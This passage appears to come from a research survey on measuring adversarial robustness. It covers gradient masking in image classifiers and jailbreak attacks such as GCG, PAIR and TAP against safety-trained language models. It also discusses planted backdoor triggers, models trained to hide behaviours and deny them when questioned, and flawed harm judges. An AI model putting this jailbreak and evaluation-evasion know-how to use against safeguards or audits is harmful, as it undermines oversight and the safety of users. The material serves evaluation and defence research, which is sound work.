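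With 400 requests, the standard error of PAIR's 82% is about five points if the two runs are independent, so chance can't explain the difference from GCG. With 40 requests, the standard error would be about 17 points.

For an image classifier, a pattern like this would point to gradient masking, because both attacks search the same small set of changes. But GCG and PAIR search different kinds of text, so R2D2 might have real robustness to GCG's strings and very little to rewritten requests. The transferred attacks help distinguish these explanations. If R2D2 had only made its gradients useless, GCG strings from other models should still have worked on it, as they did on Zephyr, but they never succeeded. R2D2 therefore seems robust to strings of this kind, and GCG's low score is misleading mainly because it is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

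The blocked attacks have no clear common feature. GCG and AutoDAN both aim for a fixed target sentence, which R2D2's training works against, whereas PAIR and TAP don't. But R2D2 also blocked most human-written jailbreaks, which have no target sentence either. This may be partly because it tends to refuse even harmless commands, so a before-and-after comparison should include harmless requests.

TAP prompts made for other models worked on R2D2 more than half the time without being adapted to it. *HarmBench* concludes that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack. Results for MixAT on Zephyr support this, since GCG and PAIR both have low success rates against it.

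The cause of CAT's weakness to PAIR is still uncertain. Running GCG strings from other models against a CAT model would be an easy test for gradient masking.

### Which jailbreaks transfer

To detect illusory robustness with transferred jailbreaks, an evaluator needs strings that would normally work on the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The more similar two models' internal representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

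The model before training is an obvious substitute, as long as training hasn't changed its representations too much. But *CCJA* (2025) found that prompts written against models with stronger safety training, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, tended to keep working on weaker ones such as Mistral and Vicuna, while success rates typically fell by about 20% in the other direction. It is therefore worth adding a second, better-defended substitute. A model with masked gradients would make a bad substitute, as the weak adversarial examples from Tramèr and colleagues' trained network show.

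How well an attack transfers also depends on the type of jailbreak. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, argue that strings tuned to produce one fixed reply overfit to the model they came from, and that coherent prompts transfer better. On average over the models in *HarmBench*, transferred TAP prompts succeeded on 48.3% of requests and transferred GCG strings on 38.8%. GCG strings are still better for detecting masking, because they keep the type of text the same and remove only the need for the target's gradients. If they fail on the trained model, the evaluator should first check that they worked on the same model before it was trained.

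## Inspecting gradients and the loss surface

When one attack succeeds where another fails, the evaluator knows that the second attack missed an adversarial example, but not why. An evaluator with access to the weights can look for the reason by measuring how the loss changes around an image and whether the gradient at that image accurately predicts the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

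### Slices through the loss

A slice shows the loss on a flat grid around an image $x$:

$$L(a,b)=L(\theta,\;x+a\,d_1+b\,d_2,\;y)$$

The direction $d_1$ usually comes from an attack, and $d_2$ is a random direction at right angles to it. Computing the loss on a 41 by 41 grid takes 1,681 forward passes and no gradients. If the loss rises and then falls between the image and the edge of the budget, a single full-size step will jump over the peak.

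Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, plotted slices of the loss surface during catastrophic overfitting, along the FGSM direction for a photograph of a dog. At first the model resisted the attack. After further training it still classified the image correctly at the full step, but some shorter steps in the same direction fooled it. The range of step sizes that fooled it grew as training continued.

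To measure how common this was, they took the images that a model classified correctly both unaltered and after a full FGSM step, and calculated

$$d=\frac{\#\{\text{images misclassified at some shorter step}\}}{\#\{\text{images correct at zero and at the full step}\}}$$

The measurement used 100 step lengths per image. In a 200-epoch run of FGSM with a random start, $d$ rose around epoch 22 as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. Around epoch 45, $d$ returned to zero and accuracy recovered, but after epoch 72 $d$ rose again and accuracy collapsed for the rest of the run. In models trained with two multi-step methods, $d$ stayed at zero throughout.

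Kim and colleagues then changed the training attack to use the shortest step along the FGSM direction that fools the model. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this method, SSAT, did much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. Training against failures along the FGSM direction therefore left many in other directions, and a slice of the loss surface along the FGSM direction could look normal despite them.

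### Gradient alignment

FGSM relies on the gradient being the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how far this holds by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

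Here $\eta$ moves each colour value by a random amount within the budget. This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it fell within a single epoch, at the same time as accuracy under PGD:

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
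| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had raised the loss nearly as much as PGD's longer search.

Local linearity also explains why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by giving the network a wider range of examples to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 attacks but forcing every colour value to move by the full budget, which makes the range as narrow as FGSM's. The model reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so the narrow range does not explain why FGSM needs a random start.

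Their own explanation is that a random start makes the change shorter. For an image with $d$ colour values and a step of size $\alpha\le2\varepsilon$, the average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2=d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right)$$

A linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance, and a random start can shorten the perturbation. With $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$, the step size that worked best for Wong and colleagues, the perturbation's typical length is 89% of FGSM's. With $\alpha=2\varepsilon$, where their random-start run collapsed, it is 100%. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost as high as the 45.60% with a random start, both with early stopping. With the full step of 8/255, it reached only 36.35%.

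The clearest evidence about what destroys gradient alignment comes from a tiny network with one layer of four filters. After the network collapsed, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

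They also turned the measurement into a training penalty called GradAlign, which adds one minus the cosine to the loss. It prevented collapse even at a budget of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM.

Low alignment does not prove that a model has collapsed. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reports that, in experiments on a simple network, high local linearity may be enough to prevent a collapse but isn't necessary. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decline gradually in FGSM runs that stayed robust. A sudden drop in alignment is therefore better evidence of collapse than any particular value.

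### Error of a linear approximation

Alignment measures direction only. The error of a linear approximation measures how far the loss itself departs from what the gradient predicts. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the largest such error within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

This limits how much FGSM can miss. FGSM finds the change with the highest predicted loss, and the true loss is never more than $\gamma$ away from the prediction. The loss at the FGSM point is therefore at least the highest prediction minus $\gamma$, and the worst loss anywhere is at most the highest prediction plus $\gamma$:

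$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta)-L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\;\le\;2\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

$\gamma$ is a maximum, which the 2019 paper estimates with 50 steps of PGD. If masking makes that search fail, the estimate will be too low. A small estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that FGSM's prediction is reliable, although a large one shows that it is unreliable.

A less expensive version compares the loss at random points. It draws two points, $x+\eta_1$ and $x+\eta_2$, and checks whether the loss between them lies on a straight line:

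$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|a L(x+\eta_1)+(1-a)L(x+\eta_2)-L\big(x+a\eta_1+(1-a)\eta_2\big)\big|^2\Big]$$

Each sample takes three forward passes. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the error was about a hundred times smaller for two robust models than for an ordinary one. For the model trained with PGD-3, the standard deviation was six times the mean, so a few images with large errors probably account for most of the average. The worst images are worth examining separately.

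Several training methods penalise errors of this kind. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the gap between the true and predicted loss with a scaled step size. ELLE penalises the error measured at random points, but one of its three CIFAR-10 runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark probably collapsed. A low error is weaker evidence of robustness when the model was trained to reduce it, and the same is true of high gradient alignment in a model trained with GradAlign.

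### The surface of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence combines scores from several layers of a network on noisy copies of an image. Its creators made an unusual argument that its gradients were useful. They started from a blank image and ran an attack towards the class "cat", with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the result had cat-like features. Many robust models have gradients that people can interpret in this way, and the attack had clearly optimised something, so gradient masking seemed unlikely.

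*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* describes how a slice showed the opposite. The evaluators chose one direction that led to an adversarial example and a random one at right angles to it. The surface was full of tall spikes, with many local minima in which a gradient attack could get stuck. They then plotted it twice more to find the cause:

- With the same random choices on every run, the surface became much smoother, but a large local minimum remained.
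- With the loss averaged over many random runs, the overall shape was stable, and only small spikes were left.

The spikes therefore came mainly from the defence's randomness, which suggested averaging gradients over many runs. However, the slices were a poor guide to how much each repair would help. Computing the attack without CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' scores, helped far more than averaging the gradients. The order of the attacks may have affected this comparison, since the 500-step attack that came first already included many random draws.

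The loss during the attack showed the same problem. PGD had trouble converging on the full defence but converged well on the version without CrossMax. Images from the attack on that version also raised the full defence's loss further than attacking it directly did. The original evaluation passed only 60% of the time on another existing test, which checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are guaranteed to exist.

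Some of the changes that fooled the defence still looked like the new class, such as a cat acquiring dog-like features. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness. Interpretable gradients are therefore not good evidence against gradient masking.

To plot a slice like this one, the evaluator needs an adversarial example to set its direction. If every attack has failed, the evaluator can use an adversarial image found with a larger budget, or the direction of a failed attack. A slice in two random directions is much less useful, because small random changes rarely fool even an undefended classifier.

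### Gradient directions before a collapse

In the FGSM runs that Pan recorded closely, the most useful signal was the cosine between the training attack's direction and the direction found by PGD. Pan measured it every 50 batches in three runs, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, giving more than half an epoch of warning.

The warning may be shorter than the curves suggest, because they are smoothed, which can make a sudden drop look gradual. In Pan's comparison of checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint and 0.00 at the next. Anyone using the cosine as an alarm should look at the raw values and measure it at least every 50 batches.

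An explanation for why gradients can change so quickly comes from *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, an ICML 2026 paper that traces the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. It determines how a weight update $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient that an attacker sees:

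$$\nabla_xL(\theta+\Delta\theta,x)\;\approx\;\nabla_xL(\theta,x)+\big(\nabla_\theta\nabla_xL\big)^{\!\top}\Delta\theta$$

If the mixed Hessian is large, an ordinary weight update can change the direction of the input gradient and flip many of the signs that FGSM relies on. This fits Pan's finding that a small change in the weights can destroy robustness while barely affecting the training loss, although Pan didn't measure the mixed Hessian.

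The ICML paper adds a penalty based on the KL divergence that keeps the mixed Hessian stable. It reports that single-step training with this penalty matches or beats multi-step training, and that the penalty also improves multi-step training. The second result suggests that the penalty does more than prevent collapses, so its success is only indirect evidence about their cause.

*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) connects the same matrix to the difficulty of training. If the attacker may change an image by a total length of at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the worst loss is about

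$$L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2$$

The curvature of this expression with respect to the weights increases as the mixed Hessian grows and as the input gradient shrinks. The derivation could help explain how training becomes unstable, but it no longer applies in a collapse, because the loss stops being locally linear.

### Smooth surfaces that mislead

Pan's PGD-10 probe missed two collapsed models. A low cosine (0.055) revealed one of them, but the other had a cosine of 0.854, higher than those of the healthy models in Pan's FGSM runs.

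A high cosine shows that two gradient attacks move the image in similar directions, but both directions can be wrong. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a small dip next to the image, FGSM and PGD both step the wrong way, so their cosine would be 1. Pan also measured the 0.854 on validation images, so it may not hold for the test images on which the model failed.

Training can also smooth the loss in exactly the place where an evaluator looks. Pan's penalty compares the model's outputs on the attacked image with those on the clean one. Another possible penalty compares them with the outputs at the random point where the attack started:

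$$\lVert f(x+\delta_0)-f(x+\delta_A)\rVert_2^2$$

The attack computes its step from the gradient at $x+\delta_0$, so this penalty favors a loss that is flat along the direction the attack follows. Training can lower the penalty by flattening the loss only where the attack measures the gradient, which leaves the rest of the perturbation budget unprotected. Pan reports measuring such a feedback loop and says that it destroyed robustness. The danger is plausible but poorly documented, since the one final score listed for a run with this penalty is a healthy 49.85% under AutoAttack.

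The cross-entropy loss of an extremely confident model is misleadingly smooth too. The slice looks flat and the linear error is tiny only because the loss barely changes when the class scores do. Gradient alignment can stay high because the cosine doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, though it is undefined if rounding makes a gradient exactly zero. An evaluator should therefore also plot the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and count the images with zero gradients.

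### What a language model's surface can show

An evaluator can plot a language model's loss as the prompt's embeddings or the model's weights change. There is no equivalent plot for text, because no sentence lies 30% of the way from one sentence to another.

The linear approximation still has a use in text attacks. When GCG considers replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$, the gradient predicts a change in loss of

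$$\Delta L\approx(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_eL$$

GCG computes the actual loss for its 512 candidates, so comparing those losses with the gradient's predictions would take almost no extra compute. If the predictions were much worse after a defence's training than before, the training would have made the gradients less useful for guiding GCG's search. This would test for masking more directly than comparing GCG's success rate with PAIR's.

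Most published surfaces in embedding space serve purposes other than detecting illusory robustness. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) plots how readily two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, answer instead of refusing as the embeddings of the user's request shift. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) shows that for harmless prompts on Vicuna, the surface is flat and close to 1, so small shifts rarely cause a refusal. The Gradient Cuff method flags a prompt as a jailbreak if the model tends to refuse it or the surface's gradient at that prompt is unusually large.

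These plots average over a whole set of prompts, which would hide the kind of spikes that revealed gradient masking in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". To look for masking in a model trained with CAT, an evaluator would need to plot loss slices for individual requests or measure gradient alignment within CAT's embedding budget.

Such a plot could also miss successful attacks if its grid is too coarse. Easley and Farquhar found that successful embedding attacks with no limits ended up with vectors of nearly the same length and direction as the originals, so vectors that produce harmful answers can lie very close to those of a request that the model refuses.

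Easley and Farquhar weakened their attack to get the intermediate success rates reported earlier. They set every gradient value below a threshold to zero, because the full attack almost always succeeded against every defence. The low success rates against AdLIRA therefore come from a deliberately weakened attack. The full attack's success also shows that AdLIRA's gradients still led the attack to harmful answers.

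How much the loss surface in embedding space reveals about text attacks depends partly on how the model maps tokens to vectors. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* finds that, for a simplified transformer, the robustness guarantee is best when the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, are neither too large nor too small. Adding a penalty based on this result to continuous adversarial training (CAT) improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in real language models.

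### Safety basins in weight space

More work has gone into plotting how safety changes with the weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen et al., 2024) shifted the weights of four open chat models along random directions and tested each shifted model on 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing near the original weights, but beyond a certain distance their safety disappeared almost all at once. The paper calls the safe region the "safety basin".

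The sharp edge partly reflects the scoring. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain keywords, so each answer scored 0 or 1. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar basins with binary scores but smooth surfaces when likelihoods were plotted. Chen, Wei and colleagues, who wrote that paper, argue that binary scoring isn't the whole explanation, because the wording of responses often changed inside a basin while the final answer stayed correct.

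A wide basin is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because attackers don't choose directions at random. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left safety unchanged at one fixed distance. When they searched for the worst direction, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the basin is wide along the direction from unaligned to aligned weights and narrow along the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

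Chen and colleagues argue that fragile weights also imply fragile inputs. Let $W$ be the embedding matrix and $\delta_W$ a harmful change to it. If $W$ can produce every possible vector, there is an input change $\delta_x$ with the same effect:

$$(W+\delta_W)x=Wx+\delta_Wx=W(x+\delta_x)\quad\text{where}\quad W\delta_x=\delta_Wx$$

But $\delta_x$ needn't correspond to a choice of tokens, so the argument predicts weakness to embedding attacks, not to text.

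Peng and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that earlier attacks had produced for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Adding small random changes to the models' weights made these prompts much less successful. The researchers suggest that this could be a simple defence, but add that attackers could optimise their prompts against several altered models at once.

Testing a defence with stored jailbreaks can overstate its robustness, because every training method moves the weights and old prompts may stop working for that reason alone. A useful control would shift the original weights randomly by the same distance and measure how much of the drop in attack success this reproduces. Running the attack again on the trained model to find new jailbreaks is a more reliable test.

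### Low loss without harm

Every slice and gradient depends on the chosen loss. Attacks on language models usually minimise $-\log p(o\mid x)$, where $o$ is a fixed compliant opening, but what matters is the chance of a harmful answer:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(o)\,P(\text{harm}\mid o)+\big(1-P(o)\big)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{not }o)$$

The loss depends only on $P(o)$, the probability of the opening. Suppose an attack raises $P(o)$ from 10% to 90%, so the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but also lowers the chance that the model continues harmfully after that opening from 80% to 5%. The chance of harm through this opening then falls from 8% to 4.5%. The attack would look successful on the loss surface even though it made this harm less likely.

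Many prompts can have an equally low loss. Beyer and colleagues point out that whether an attack causes harm therefore depends on which of these prompts its search tends to find.

The opposite error can occur when a model avoids the target text but still gives harmful answers in other words. Beyer and colleagues treat R2D2's results as an example of data leakage, because its training covered the target texts that some test attacks later aimed for. A slice of the target loss around an R2D2 prompt might therefore look very safe even though the model is vulnerable to PAIR.

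Easley and Farquhar's evaluation measures loss and harmfulness separately. Their attack minimises the loss on the first 16 tokens of a harmful answer, and a judge then reads the model's complete response. An evaluator could take both measurements at a few dozen points on a slice of the loss surface, generating several answers at each point and plotting the loss alongside the share of answers the judge calls harmful.

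## Testing whether the evaluation could have found a failure

A model can score high on robustness because it is robust or because the attack was badly built. One way to tell which is to try the attack on a model in which the evaluator has planted a weakness. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure on the model being evaluated is weak evidence of robustness.

### Planting an adversarial input

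Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into the binarisation test. The evaluator keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, and replaces that one with a new layer that has only two classes. For each test image $x$, the evaluator then:

1. draws random images close to $x$ and others at the edge of the perturbation budget;
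2. trains the new layer to put $x$ and the close images in class 0 and the edge images in class 1;
3. skips $x$ if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly;
4. runs the original attack on $x$.

With $f^*$ for the old layers and $g$ for the new one, every edge image $x_b$ satisfies

$$g(f^*(x))=0,\qquad g(f^*(x_b))=1,\qquad \lVert x_b-x\rVert_\infty=\varepsilon$$

So each edge image is an adversarial input within the budget, and a good attack should find one of them or something similar. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. Any gradient masking in the old layers remains, so the attack meets much the same obstacles as on the original model.

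The test can be so easy that a random guess finds a planted input. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random search with about as many queries as the attack. They recommend starting with a hard version of the test, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then checking that random search does much worse.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. All 13 defences were much less robust than reported, so this result measures how often the test exposes a flawed evaluation, not how common flawed evaluations are.

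The most convincing case is a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken yet. The original attack scored 0.04 on the test, so it missed the planted input on 96% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some layers kept updating their stored statistics during the attack, which changed the model. They froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

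Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder.

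Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken their defences. A low test score is therefore a reason to distrust a high robust accuracy, but not a low one, since the adversarial inputs behind a low accuracy are proof in themselves. (This is the test that the original evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" passed only 60% of the time.)

Defences that reject suspicious images need an extra version of the test, because an attack could pass the ordinary one without accounting for the detector. In the extra version, the attack must find an adversarial input that the detector rejects, and an attack has to pass both versions. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions, and an attack that accounted for the detector cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

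### Finding the fault in an attack

A failed binarisation test doesn't show what is wrong with the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six warning signs that an evaluator can compute automatically, each with a repair:

| Warning sign | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
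| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial input but returned a later, harmless one | Keep the best input found |
| Unfinished search | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The input fools a substitute model but not the defence | Attack the complete defence |
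| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | Change the loss |

The third fault was in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries at the time.

An ensemble defence by Pang and colleagues illustrates the fourth. Its original evaluation used ten steps of PGD and gave 48% robust accuracy. To check whether a search of $n$ steps has finished, Pintor and colleagues take the lowest attack loss found up to each step, $\hat L^{(i)}$, and calculate how much of the total improvement came in the last $k=10$ steps:

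$$D=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

An image is flagged when $D$ is 1% or more, and here every image was flagged. This was unavoidable because the whole run was only ten steps long, so the last ten steps accounted for any progress the attack made and $D$ was 1. The warning was still correct, since robust accuracy fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps.

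No indicator was triggered in a sound evaluation of an adversarially trained model, which kept 48% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. The results were less clear for six newer robust models. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per model, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image could still search well within a limit of 8/255. A triggered indicator shows that the attack has a fault, but not how much fixing the fault would change the score.

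### Planted weaknesses in language models

For a language model, the evaluator can similarly plant a backdoor by training the model to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The evaluator then checks whether the attack finds the trigger or another input that works equally well. Two competitions have done something close to this.

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely the model's output matched the target and one for how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones.

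The public implementation of GCG scored 0.068 for producing the targets. Each target had at least ten inputs that would produce it, so this attack clearly failed the test. The winning team also used GCG and scored 0.987, partly because it started new searches from triggers it already knew, which an evaluator of a real defence couldn't do. Even so, a low success rate for GCG can depend more on the version of GCG than on the model.

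On the second score, the winners reached only 0.167, which is close to chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the score for random sentences at 0.14 and attributes it to accidental overlaps of short phrases. The winning attack had found other inputs that worked just as well as the planted ones. That is enough for a jailbreak evaluation, where any working input counts. But it also means the model had many weaknesses besides the planted ones, so the result doesn't show that the attack could find a rare one.

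Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest closer to jailbreaking. They planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models, a piece of text that made the model comply with any harmful request. Contestants searched for text with the same effect, and a reward model scored how harmful the answers were. The best of the 12 submissions had 91% of the planted triggers' total effect, the sixth 59% and the eighth 23%. Only one submitted text had a stronger effect than the trigger planted in the same model.

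The two best teams compared the five models to see which tokens' embeddings had changed most in training. Someone testing a single model usually can't do this. The third team used a genetic search instead and achieved 65%.

How a weakness is trained into a model also affects whether an evaluation finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With the same tool, it succeeded in 83 to 87% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training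 against confessing.

An evaluation that finds one kind of planted weakness may miss another. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, similarly reports that detectors easily overfit to the examples their developers worked with.

None of these studies planted a jailbreak in an adversarially trained model such as CAT to see whether the usual attacks would find it. An evaluator could fine-tune a CAT model to comply with harmful requests written in one unusual style, then run GCG and PAIR on it. Random rewriting of the requests should serve as a baseline, as random search does for images. The evaluator would also need to check that the fine-tuning hadn't damaged the rest of the defence.

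### Implementation errors and leaked training data

Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable setups. They tested 100 requests, so each rate has a standard error of about four points and the smaller differences could be chance. The whitespace error on Llama 2 had a larger effect, lowering GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%. The error is hard to notice because the missing token is invisible in printed text.

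Errors like this weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is, but other errors make it look less robust than it is. For example, some GCG implementations produce token sequences that no typed text can produce, so an attack may succeed in the experiment but be useless to a real user. This made little difference in Beyer and colleagues' comparison, where the result was 78% under a common filter and 77% under a stricter one. They recommend storing every attack as plain text and passing it to the model as a user would.

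Training on a test's requests or target texts, as with R2D2, also makes a defence look better. Beyer and colleagues looked for signs of such leakage in other models using a request to write a blog post. They measured the probability each model assigned to an answer that began with the compliant opening common to most HarmBench targets. Models trained with circuit breakers, CAT or latent adversarial training gave this answer an extremely low probability, even though the request was harmless.

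That would hinder any attack aimed at this opening. But Beyer and colleagues measured loss here, not attack success, so this doesn't show how much leakage inflates the published scores. Attacking the same models with new requests and differently worded targets would give an estimate. To prevent leakage, Beyer and colleagues propose fixed, separate sets of requests for training and testing, and regular releases of new test requests.

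### Judges under attack

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with people's on a fixed set of answers. Attacks and defences can change how answers look, which may make the judge much less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit of a popular judge, StrongREJECT, under these conditions. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT rated the answers, and people then scored 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, meaning that the model at least partly complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work in practice.

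Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, and accuracy was often close to the 50% that guessing would give. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed this. One judge scored a harmful answer from Llama higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

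These figures exaggerate how bad judges are in general. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Because nobody labelled the unflagged answers, the audit also can't measure how often StrongREJECT passes harmful answers as harmless.

When a judge flags harmless answers, the measured attack success rate rises and the defence looks weaker than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. At a precision of 22%, an evaluator would need 13 flagged answers to be 95% sure that at least one was harmful, if the judge's errors were independent.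 They probably aren't, because a judge that misclassifies one answer is likely to misclassify similar ones. It is therefore better to read the flagged answers.

Illusory robustness comes from the opposite error, in which the judge misses harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers in the style of a story. People's labels didn't change, but HarmBench's judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers (36%), up from 6 (12%). Rewriting the answers as bullet points had almost no effect. A defence that only changes a model's style could therefore lower the measured attack success without making the model safer.

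Judge errors can also distort a comparison between two models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 result in which, according to an automated judge, OpenAI's o1 resisted 87.5% of 313 jailbreak attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people rated the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be chance. Disagreement between the two judges Beyer and colleagues tested also varied by up to 24% between models, even among four built on the same Mistral 7B. This is worrying for defence research, which usually compares a trained model with the one it started from.

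### Few requests and single answers

Suppose that an attack fails on all of 100 requests. As with Pan's four clean runs, the highest true success rate $q$ compatible with this at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-q)^{100}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 2.95\%$$

The attack could therefore still succeed on about one request in 34. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 requests without a success.

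This calculation is about new requests, tested in the same way. It doesn't cover a user who asks the same question again. Most evaluations use greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that greedy generation never produces can still appear. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 is

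$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If each sampled answer had the same 1% chance of being harmful for all 100 requests, greedy generation could easily give a success rate of zero, while a user who sampled 100 answers per request would get at least one harmful answer for about 63 of the requests. The 2.95% limit would be correct for greedy answers but far too low for this user.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to separate attacks that test one final prompt from attacks that count any success among many attempts, and to check successes of the second kind by hand.

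They also give the best argument for small samples, which is that a large effect can be detected with few requests. They point to an adaptive attack that reached very high success rates on 50 requests. If an attack succeeds on all 50, its true success rate is above 94% with 95% confidence, which is more than enough to refute a defence. Forty requests were also enough to show that PAIR does far better against CAT than against MixAT on Qwen2.5-32B, since it succeeded on 26 requests against CAT and one against MixAT.

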